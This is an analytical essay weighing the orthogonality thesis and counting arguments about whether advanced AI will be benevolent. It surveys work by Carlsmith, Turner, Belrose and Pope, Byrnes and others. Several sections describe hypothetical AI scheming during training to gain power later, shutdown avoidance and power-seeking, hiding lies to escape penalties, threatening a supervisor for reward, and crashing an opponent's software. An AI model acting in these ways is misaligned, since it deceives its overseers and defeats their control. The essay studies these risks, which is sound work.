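The possibility reading allows for kind geniuses, so the existence of one is no evidence against it. A cruel genius supports the thesis, but only a small part of it. The case of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, is evidence for just one of the many combinations of intelligence and goals that the thesis covers.

Armstrong draws more from the human sample by pointing to the variety of human goals. People have devoted themselves to religion, accountancy, conceptual art and serial murder. He argues that for any goal a person has ever had, however strange, we could build a machine of human-level intelligence with the same goal, at least by copying that person's brain in software. This is a good existence proof, provided that such copying is possible. But it covers only goals that somebody has had, which probably excludes wanting only to count sand.

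Armstrong extends the argument to things people do as a means to something else. With a gun to their heads, people will file papers or push buttons in a set order, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. He proposes combining the gunman and the worker in one machine, where a simple component checks progress towards some goal and punishes the rest of the system if there isn't any. The machine as a whole would pursue the goal competently. It is less clear whether it would want the goal for its own sake, since the worker inside it would still mainly want to avoid punishment.

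There are no evolved cases above the human level, so support for the thesis there has to come from arguments about what could be built, such as the paperclip planner. Armstrong offers another, in which a human-level machine with some goal G is connected to an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions. The human-level machine thinks of possible actions, asks the oracle what would result from each, and takes the one that best achieves G. The pair would be far more capable than any human and would pursue G. Anyone who thinks that superintelligent machines can't have goal G must therefore explain why no one could build the oracle, or why it would stop working when connected to a machine with that goal.

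| Claim | Evidence it needs | What evolved minds provide |
|---|---|---|
| A human-level mind can be benevolent | One case | Proof |
| A human-level mind can lack concern for those who depend on it | One case | Proof |
| A human-level mind can have almost any final goal | Very many cases, or a construction | Proof only for goals that some person has had |
| A mind far above human level can have almost any final goal | A construction | No cases |
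| Intelligence and benevolence are independent among all minds | A measure over minds, and a fair sample | Weak links among people, and no fair sample of other minds |
| The minds people build will probably be benevolent | Evidence about how people build them | Very little |

The weak links among people are those in the meta-analyses of psychopathy.

### If understanding is enough to motivate

Moral realists who think that anyone who fully understands morality will act on it deny the possibility reading. If they are right, a superintelligent sand-counter is impossible in principle. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that this position requires moral realism, moral internalism, and the ability of any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn the moral facts. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall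 Order". Someone who gave the first claim a 50% chance, and each later claim a 50% chance if the earlier ones were true, would give the combination a 12.5% chance, which is low but much too high to ignore.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate without any separate desire. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override a moral belief. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming that belief. Or it might work so differently from us that it had nothing we would call beliefs and desires. These replies show that moral realism alone doesn't refute the thesis, but they don't refute the full combination, because on that view sufficient intelligence rules out all three possibilities.

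Yudkowsky notes that most philosophers who call themselves internalists make a smaller claim, roughly that when people call something right, part of what they mean is that it motivates them. He then imagines a paperclip maker that can predict exactly what people will say and think about right and wrong but isn't motivated by any of it. A realist can answer that such a machine doesn't truly understand rightness. The realist can say the same about clever murderers, so pointing to them won't settle the dispute. But if true understanding means more than accurate prediction, a machine might be able to outwit everyone without it. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at achieving goals, would then no longer guarantee good behaviour.

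A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed another route to convergence. Perhaps a machine can improve itself past a certain level only if it can solve confusing problems that nobody knows how to state precisely, as philosophers try to do, and perhaps this ability would lead any such machine to decide that one particular goal was right. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that convergence was very unlikely, not impossible, and that he couldn't see why this ability should lead to any particular goal. The commenter pointed out that humans have the ability and also choose some of their goals by reflection, unlike animals and existing programs. But humans are the only example in that comparison of a species with the ability.

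Even if every superintelligent machine became moral, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something better at it. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested using nearly all of the accessible universe for pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for us. The machine would be benevolent on the largest scale, but whether it accepted the compromise would depend on what morality required.

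### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to combining the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They think the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, but that a machine would need general intelligence like ours to escape control. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

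Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program. People who worry about AI suppose the program could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the things it could realise from the things it couldn't. They don't claim to have proved that a generally intelligent machine must have good goals, but they think orthogonality for general intelligence would need substantial new arguments to be credible. They are therefore questioning the support for the possibility reading in that case, rather than estimating how likely good goals are.

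Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental. A superintelligent paperclip maker could think about whether to preserve ecosystems instead. To choose between the two goals, it would need a standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. It would therefore usually keep its goal. But if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip maker switched to preserving ecosystems, and offered 10^17 paperclips in return, the paperclip maker would switch for the sake of paperclips.

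Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad in itself. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the program would conclude that killing everyone isn't bad, and greater intelligence would make it less likely to get this wrong. He admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of the dispute.

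We can't decide between Müller and Cannon's view and Häggström's by looking at human behaviour. Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so an intelligent mind can do this. It doesn't follow that every intelligent mind must. Nor does it follow that its goals would become kinder, since people have also reasoned their way into cruel ideologies. Häggström suspects that we are flexible because we don't know clearly what we want. If so, a machine with a clearer goal might be more intelligent than we are and less open to persuasion. His reply works well for a machine whose every decision serves one fixed goal, but humans are not like that, and built minds may not be either.

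As a machine reflects, its goals might drift until they settle. Orthogonality suggests that it could settle on almost any final goal, and the full realist combination suggests that it would settle on only one. Häggström credits Armstrong with pointing out a middle position, in which there could be a moderate number of stable goals, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have a limited choice of final goal.

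### Intelligence that needs values

The paperclip construction assumes that intelligence can be separated from values, which Francis Heylighen questions in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026). A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Over 60 turns that makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, far too many to examine, and the real world offers many more. Any intelligent system must therefore ignore nearly everything it could think about. In his view it needs values to pick out what is relevant, as animals use pain, taste and curiosity. He concludes that a machine with one rigid goal and no other values could not work out which possibilities to consider.

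This is a persuasive argument that intelligence needs some values, but a weaker one about which values it needs. The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it looks at only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. It learned which moves deserve attention by winning and losing, without any concern for people. Heylighen could reply that board games have fixed rules, and that methods for narrowing a search in one field often fail in others. But the person who makes paperclips for pay already has a broad sense of what is relevant, and uses it to make paperclips. A machine might do the same with whatever mixture of interests it needed to think well.

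Heylighen's other argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. He argues that because they learn to predict text written by people, they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a word like "wrong", because that is what people write. Further training on human feedback strengthens this tendency. If someone asked such a model for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, he thinks the plan would never include using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to these models.

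If the thesis is only about what is possible, that conclusion doesn't follow. Systems trained on human text could have a very strong tendency toward humane values, and other systems could still lack them. The argument is stronger as a claim about likelihood, because it concerns a method that people actually use to build minds. But human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and the speeches of tyrants, and a model that predicts them well must learn how cruel people think. A model can also know what people value without caring about it. Heylighen himself accepts that users can sometimes get around the safeguards that developers build into these models.

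He thus denies that an intelligence without values could function in the real world, but his account allows intelligent systems to have different values. He thinks natural selection makes organisms selfish at the most basic level, while developers and users select language models for usefulness. He also warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because if the copies varied and competed for electricity, selection could favour whichever spread fastest, and they might evolve values that conflict with ours.

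## Whether counting possible minds gives a probability

If the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, it can't tell us how likely a dangerous machine is. Some people try to get a probability by counting:

1. An intelligent machine could have any of a vast number of final goals.
2. Very few of those goals would be good for humans.
3. So an intelligent machine will probably have a goal that is bad for humans.

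The third step also needs the premise that whatever gives the machine its goal doesn't strongly favour the few good goals. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories build cars every day. Joe Carlsmith uses this example in *Scheming AIs* (2023) to warn against counting outcomes while ignoring how people select among them.

The second step isn't obvious, because a goal can differ from ours and still be harmless. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals aren't quite what we would want, but that is no reason to expect a disaster. People could therefore live with more goals than those that exactly match their own, though nobody knows how many more.

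People who count possible goals assume that every possible mind is equally likely to arise, but they have no sample of minds to support this. Those who hopefully infer that intelligent minds are usually kind do have a sample, but they treat a few related minds as if they were representative.

Not everyone who fears AI relies on counting possible minds, but some well-known statements are hard to read any other way. Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that counting is the core of the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The essay quotes a prediction that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of drawing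 them at random. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar.

### What "most" means

Among ten people, "most" means at least six, but it has no such obvious meaning for possible goals, because there are infinitely many of them. Suppose the bad goals are to replace humanity with one paperclip, two paperclips and so on, and the good goals are to look after humanity and plant one tree, two trees and so on. We can pair every bad goal with a good one and have none left over, so neither list is longer. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals needs "an actual measure" and that he uses "count" only as a loose approximation. A real computer has a finite number of possible settings, which we could count in principle, but we would still have to decide how likely each one is.

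Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't give a single probability, because there are different ways to do it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose its two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord, the answer is 1/4. Each method makes a different set of choices equally likely, so the question has no single answer until we specify how to draw the chord.

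The same difficulty arises with a short list of goals. Suppose there are ten possible goals and only one is benevolent. If all ten are equally likely, the chance of a benevolent machine is 10%. But someone might decide that the other nine are variations on three goals, and give each of the four goals the same chance. The chance of a benevolent machine would then be 25%, although nothing about the machine has changed.

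Another common measure gives more weight to goals that are simpler to describe. Each extra bit (binary digit) in a goal's description halves the goal's weight. If the nine bad goals have equally long descriptions and a weight of 1 each, and the benevolent goal has weight w, the chance of benevolence is w/(w + 9).

| How we weight the goals | Weight of the benevolent goal | Chance of benevolence |
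|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 10% |
| By simplicity, benevolent goal 3 bits shorter | 8 | 47% |
| By simplicity, benevolent goal 3 bits longer | 1/8 | 1.4% |

Bostrom remarks that simple goals would be easier to give a machine than human-like ones. This supports the last row only if machines are most likely to end up with the goals that are easiest to write down.

The length of a description also depends on the language. A language with a single word for "what is good for people" could make the benevolent goal the shortest of the ten. Carlsmith notes that computer scientists often ignore the choice of language, because changing it alters the length of any description by at most a fixed amount. But in this example, the six-bit difference between the last two rows changes the odds of benevolence by a factor of 64.

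### Carlsmith's counting argument

The best-known version of the argument, made by Carlsmith in 2023, concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith considers only AIs that score highly in training, so his count already allows for some selection. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a test. An AI that isn't scheming will do well only if it wants something closely tied to that task, such as the coins or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, including paperclips, staples or happiness, because a high score helps it survive until it can pursue its real goal. On this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers would score highly, so training will probably produce a schemer.

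This is a count of schemers, not malevolent minds. A schemer that wants happiness for everyone could be benevolent, and an AI that cares only about its reward is not benevolent even if it never schemes.

Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this "strict" argument, because it assumes training is equally likely to produce any of the high scorers. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he picks a restaurant at random, he will probably eat Chinese food, but if he prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Training may likewise be more likely to produce one kind of AI than another.

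Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large majority. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of training can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would then cancel the schemers' advantage, and training a very large model may take more than a million. He made up the ratio for illustration. The steps help only if training has some reason to prefer AIs that don't scheme, perhaps because plotting takes effort that could go into the task.

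He is more persuaded by an argument he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good reason to think training will avoid it. He describes this version as unprincipled and informal. It is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but "substantial" could mean 5% or 50%, and we can't tell which from the count.

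### Networks that learn to add

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers after training on only 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums, and 19,999 possible answers to each. An astronomical number of functions (ways of assigning an answer to every sum) get those 992 right, and almost all of them give nonsense for the rest. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. But networks trained this way can solve sums that weren't in their training data.

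Some networks fit their training examples but fail on new ones, and training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for such networks. They found many that were almost perfect on the training examples but under 53% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these networks and reached one with 98.5% accuracy.

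Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted a network's possible internal settings, which are what training adjusts. A simple function can correspond to far more settings than a complicated one. Suppose a computer has n bits of memory and a function takes up L of them. The other n − L bits can have any values, so 2^(n − L) ways of filling the memory give the same function. Each bit saved doubles that number, the same factor of two as in the example of ten goals. If we count settings, we should expect networks to learn simple rules such as addition.

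This answers the addition example well, but it makes the count much less informative. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that if we weight everything by simplicity, it isn't clear what the counting adds. The commenter gave the example of a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time.

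Another answer is that a network that adds wrongly will give wrong answers when someone tests it, while a capable schemer will give the right answers whatever its goal. Its success on new problems would then be little evidence of what that goal is. This is a serious objection to relying on the addition example, though it applies only to systems that can scheme. The commenter who raised it agreed that counting would provide negligible evidence if such scheming were ruled out for other reasons.

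Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting a counting argument can't justify so low a figure, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. The rest of their case depends on what they think training favours, and needs separate evidence.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that people often summarise as "most goals lead an agent to seek power". The agent in the theorem moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and maximises its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function is a list of the rewards for each state. We can take any such list and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. Roughly, the theorem is that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, keeping options open maximises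 reward under at least as many of the shuffled lists as closing them off does.

For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it can choose one of three other states and remain there for good. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the off state and the three others. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or 75%.

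Here "most" means most of the shuffled versions of a reward function, each counted once, in a fixed environment, not most possible minds or most of the goals that trained systems acquire. Developers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them. A hospital would reward a machine for curing patients, and would never consider swapping the rewards for cured and dead patients. Developers who want a machine to accept being switched off can choose one of the 6 assignments in which being switched off brings the highest reward.

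Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), went further than the theorem and predicted that "most possible formal objectives" would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Even if this is true, we can't tell how probable that incentive is in the machines people will build without knowing which objectives those machines are likely to have. Turner himself later criticized counting arguments.

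### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random goals, and examines what would follow. Her goals are random in the sense that we don't expect her to like any outcome more than any other, she is equally likely to like an outcome more or less than we expect, and learning how much she likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she likes any other.

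In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. If there are three or more acts, and her desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This is because she chooses the act with the highest score, and an act with many possible outcomes is scored by their average, which is seldom extreme. In one of Gallow's examples, her chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds that she tends to protect her current desires and to prefer acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to protect her own life or to acquire resources, and concludes that these results support a forecast of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

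But it matters how we group the acts. Suppose Sia has ten options, each equally likely to be her favourite, and nine of them begin with acquiring resources. There is then a 90% chance that she will acquire resources, even though she isn't biased towards any particular option. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that critics should dispute his probability distribution over Sia's desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead.

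Christian Tarsney's 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes weaker assumptions. It treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of preferences in advance, and leaves out agents that don't care what happens. Tarsney proves that, under these assumptions, an agent choosing between two positions is more likely to choose the one that offers everything the other does and something extra. This supports the idea that power is useful for many goals. But real choices usually involve giving something up, and in those cases the more likely choice can depend on how possible preferences are weighted.

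His proof of this works with three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four. With one kind of power, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. With the other kind, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one (scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0) expects a score of 1 from the first kind of power and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome (scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0) expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Even if we assume that an agent is no more likely to like one outcome than another, we still don't know which kind of power it will choose, because that depends on how many outcomes it likes.

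Tarsney thinks the results predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which an agent with almost any goal would find attractive. But he gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

In 2026, Thorstad added that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Counting single goals leaves out agents like this, who have several goals that limit how they pursue each one. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that many agents would seek power even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

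### What a count is worth

The recent debate is more about how much the proportion of bad goals matters once we know something about training than about whether most goals are bad. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one defender of counting put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about 1 in 10^9999. The defender's estimate rose to roughly 20% for a network first trained on existing data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. These were only the first numbers that came to mind, but they illustrate the defender's view that estimating the odds depends almost entirely on understanding how training changes them.

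The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. But plenty of intelligent animals have legs, because natural selection often favours them. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the less it reflects how developers train AI systems.

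Refusing to give any probability doesn't avoid the problem either. The same defender proposed a bet in which you win a billion dollars if humanity survives superintelligence and lose one cent if it doesn't, assuming you would be safe either way. Someone who cares only about expected winnings and accepts the bet is committed to a very weak claim about probability, that humanity's chance of survival is at least about 1 in 100 billion.

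### The burden of proof

Some defenders say that counting possible minds puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a machine to be benevolent, without claiming that it gives a probability. Nobody has seen the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy, but we can be confident that its coastlines don't match ours. We don't need a precise measure over possible planets to say so, because a match would be an extraordinary coincidence. If benevolence is a similarly narrow outcome, anyone who expects it should explain why it would happen.

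This is a good reply to someone who expects a machine to be kind because it will be clever, or who says the chances must be 50% because it will either be kind or not. But the comparison with planets leaves out the developers, who train AI systems on human writing and try to make them helpful. This may not work, but it is a reason to expect a closer match than chance would produce. A good outcome also may not require a match as exact as two identical coastlines, since a machine could have many goals unlike ours and still treat us well.

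People who are confident of disaster also have a burden of proof. If they say that a benevolent AI is vanishingly unlikely "no matter how it was trained", they need an argument that covers every training method, and the number of possible goals doesn't provide one.

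## Predicting minds from how they are made

Machines' goals will depend on how people make the machines, so we can't predict those goals from the number of possible ones. Bostrom describes three ways to predict the behaviour of a superintelligent machine that nobody has built yet.

The first way to predict a machine's goal is to look at its designers. If they know how to give it a lasting goal of their choice, we can predict that goal by finding out who they are and what they want, but the prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that they can do this.

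The second is inheritance. If someone copied a human brain into software in great detail, the copy might keep the person's motives even after engineers made it far more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later changes could corrupt those motives. A language model also inherits something from people, but it learns from their writing rather than copying their brains.

The third method is to look for reasons that agents with many different goals would share. An agent that wants something in the future usually has a reason to keep existing and to keep wanting it. Bostrom adds that software agents, which can copy themselves, might care less about the survival of any one copy than about that of their goals. This method works better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would serve their goals. But it predicts only what an agent will do as a means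 to its goals, so we can't use it to determine whether the agent is benevolent.

Evolved minds can inform a forecast only through causes that training shares. Suppose that something in people's biology or upbringing makes them kind, and let s be the probability that training a machine reproduces it. Suppose also that the machine has a 90% chance of being benevolent if training does reproduce it, and a 10% chance if not. The overall chance is then

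0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

This is 18% if s is 0.1 and 82% if s is 0.9. Meeting more kind people doesn't change s. To estimate s, we have to find out what makes people kind and whether anything in training has the same effect.

### The house-cleaning robot

Bostrom's first method treats giving a machine its goals as a separate job from making it capable. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed this in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published in 2020 as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He imagined developers training a robot to clean houses by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot might throw away valuable objects because they were dusty, or tear open a cushion to get at the dust inside. The developers wouldn't have anything that looked like a capable cleaner until they found a better way to convey what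 people want from one.

On this view, making a machine useful includes working on its goals, so too little work on goals delays useful machines. A brilliant machine with an absurd goal might be possible, but developers who shape goals and abilities together would be unlikely to build one by accident.

The history of chatbots since then partly supports Garfinkel. In 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times as large that hadn't been trained this way. Safety researchers had helped to develop the technique, and it made the models useful to the public.

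However, a torn cushion is easy to see, and developers have a commercial reason to correct faults that they or their customers notice. A robot that stole only when nobody was checking would still sell as well as an honest one. Garfinkel's argument therefore gives us more reason to expect machines that behave well in ordinary use than to expect benevolent machines.

### Wild animals and tame ones

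Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has argued that AI systems are already evolving by natural selection. Systems differ from one another, new versions inherit traits from old ones, and companies keep the versions that succeed. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and unequal success. Hendrycks fears that competition between companies and between armies will favour deceptive systems that seek power, much as competition in nature favours selfish animals.

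Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for evolution by natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolutionary processes on a set of scales, from fully to barely Darwinian, and Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders choose which dogs reproduce and have mostly selected against aggression.

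Boudry's 2025 essay, also called *The Selfish Machine*, judges whether an animal is domesticated by whether humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems meet the test more clearly, because people still decide which systems to develop and release. Boudry also disputes the worry that commercial competition will make developers careless. He argues that airlines compete fiercely, but flying became much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. He adds that even hostile governments want weapons that obey them.

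These examples depend on buyers being able to see the danger. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. Darwin meant to show how powerful natural selection is, but the remark also describes a weakness of domestication. A developer who rewards friendly behaviour selects for whatever produces it when observed, which might be concern for people or an accurate idea of what the developer wants to see. Boudry also concedes that breeding has not removed everything that natural selection put into animals, since cattle still struggle when they are about to die.

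Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. So the selfishness of evolved animals is some guide to how machines that evolve in the same way would behave, but a poor guide to machines that people select for usefulness.

### Two processes made every human mind

Natural selection shaped the human genome over many generations, and each person's brain then learns over a lifetime. Before we use people as evidence about AI, we have to decide which of these two processes training resembles.

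The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread across many fields while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect it often point out that humans went from stone tools to rockets in a very short time by evolutionary standards. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that AI training does not resemble natural selection.

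Pope explains the human case by a bottleneck between generations. Most animals learn all their lives but pass on only their genes, so almost everything they learned is lost when they die. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection makes a single adjustment. Once humans could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

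AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they don't let a system learn for a billion steps, make one small change to its design and then erase everything it learned. Pope compares evolution to a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. Some of its cars exploded, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from them. Pope accepts that AI could advance suddenly for other reasons, especially if AI systems contribute to AI research, as they now do.

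Pope makes the same argument about values. He argues that contraception is not a warning that trained systems won't want what their trainers rewarded, because no sensible developer would copy what evolution did. In his account, evolution built a learner whose own rewards didn't include evolution's "objective", gave it vastly more learning than evolution itself had done, and never intervened while it learned.

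Pope's rule is that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution as evidence. The rule is right, but both conditions have to hold. Someone who is only 80% sure that the cause is absent should still give the human case some weight. His argument is stronger for the sudden growth of culture, where he identifies a specific cause, than for values, where researchers know much less about what training does.

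Pope still thinks we can learn from humans. He and Alexander Turner have argued that researchers neglect the other process, learning within a lifetime. Some people care about dogs, diamonds or strangers. No gene contains a list of these things, so some sequence of causes must have led a person's brain to value them. Turner and Pope think researchers who want a machine to care about something should start by finding those causes rather than by studying idealised mathematical agents. They explicitly reject the argument that because kindness developed in people, it will develop in machines.

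One critic replied that human kindness may depend on people having roughly equal power, since we often treat animals badly. Turner answered that this is reasoning by analogy and leaves the causes unexplained. Some people care deeply about animals, and parents love children much weaker than themselves. Pope added that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes.

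He also argued from how much people vary. Picking the kindest of a thousand people is equivalent to making only about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2^10 is 1,024. If that person is much kinder than average, human kindness has not reached its limit. This is a reasonable claim about humans, but we can't infer from variation between human brains what happens without a human brain. Turner admitted that he could explain only parts of the causal story. He and Pope have given a good reason to study people, but we can't make the forecast until we know what such studies find.

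### Kind aliens and their machines

Yudkowsky and Soares think that kindness may be fairly common among evolved species and still rare among machines. In *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they imagine two birds discussing what aliens might value. The birds' species evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird doubts that many aliens have a sense of humour or care about stones, because those traits came from odd turns in the birds' history. She thinks love and friendship are less of an accident, and could imagine them in "quite a few evolved species". But she is less hopeful about a machine that the aliens might build, because it would be made by such a different process.

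The birds' conversation illustrates why a survey of evolved species wouldn't settle what machines will be like, though it offers no evidence about aliens. Evolved species might often need to raise offspring and keep allies. If those needs produce love, love could arise on many planets without ever arising in a machine that has neither need.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for pessimism about machines, which they say is unrelated to the orthogonality thesis. They believe that strange, unintended preferences are the easiest to instil with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network to reduce its errors. Experiments can test this claim because it concerns a particular method. The contrast between aliens and machines is also less sharp for a machine trained on its makers' writing. If the birds were affectionate, their machine would have been trained on descriptions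 of affection, though it could understand the feeling without sharing it.

### Byrnes on ruthless machines

Boudry assumed that natural selection was the only likely source of selfishness. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that common methods of building AI can produce ruthlessness without natural selection. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits from doing so, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent this.

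He presents the argument as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who finds the prediction bizarre. The optimist says that the only minds we have ever met are humans and language models, and that almost none of them are ruthless sociopaths. The optimist therefore asks why we should expect a mind picked at random to be one.

Byrnes asks how anyone would "pick some random mind", since minds don't appear out of nowhere. If we chose things at random, we would mostly get objects like clods of earth, which aren't ruthless because they aren't intelligent. This is a good answer, and it applies equally to pessimists who argue by counting possible minds. The optimist's sample is also smaller than it looks, because language models learn from human writing and so aren't independent of the human cases.

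Byrnes then asks how a machine could do something impressive, such as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must explain how the machine finds actions that work. He thinks only two explanations are realistic.

One way an AI system can gain abilities is by imitation, which means learning to predict what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Byrnes thinks that language models get most of their abilities this way, and that they are not ruthless by default because most of the people they imitate are not.

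The other is a search for actions that bring about a desired result. This includes planning ahead and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Nothing built into the search rules out cruel or dishonest methods. For example, drugging a person can earn a reward meant for making them happy, and a system penalised for lying can avoid the penalty by hiding its lies.

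In a later piece, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes gives a real, small-scale example. A student used a process modelled on evolution to create a program that would win at five-in-a-row on an infinite board. The program learned to make moves so far away that its opponent's software crashed, and it won by default. Byrnes also suggests testing any proposed reward by asking how to maximise it by any means. If the reward is a supervisor pressing a button to approve good work, this question soon makes us think of threatening the supervisor, whereas we would naturally have thought of a machine that tries to be helpful.

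People are an awkward case for this argument, because Byrnes believes that human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning. He attributes their kindness to unusual innate rewards that evolution gave us, including the social instincts. He is trying to find out how these work, and thinks a similar solution for machines probably exists. He rightly says only "probably", because kindness might also depend on having a human body and growing up in a human community at human speed.

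Byrnes's forecast depends on his view that imitating existing people is not enough for superintelligence. Humans in the Ice Age had much the same brains as we do and no textbooks, yet their descendants invented writing, mathematics and industry. Byrnes thinks superintelligence would need to make this kind of progress by itself. Someone will either change language models so that they can do it or invent another kind of AI that can. He expects the second, but thinks both would rely on search and so lead to ruthless machines by default.

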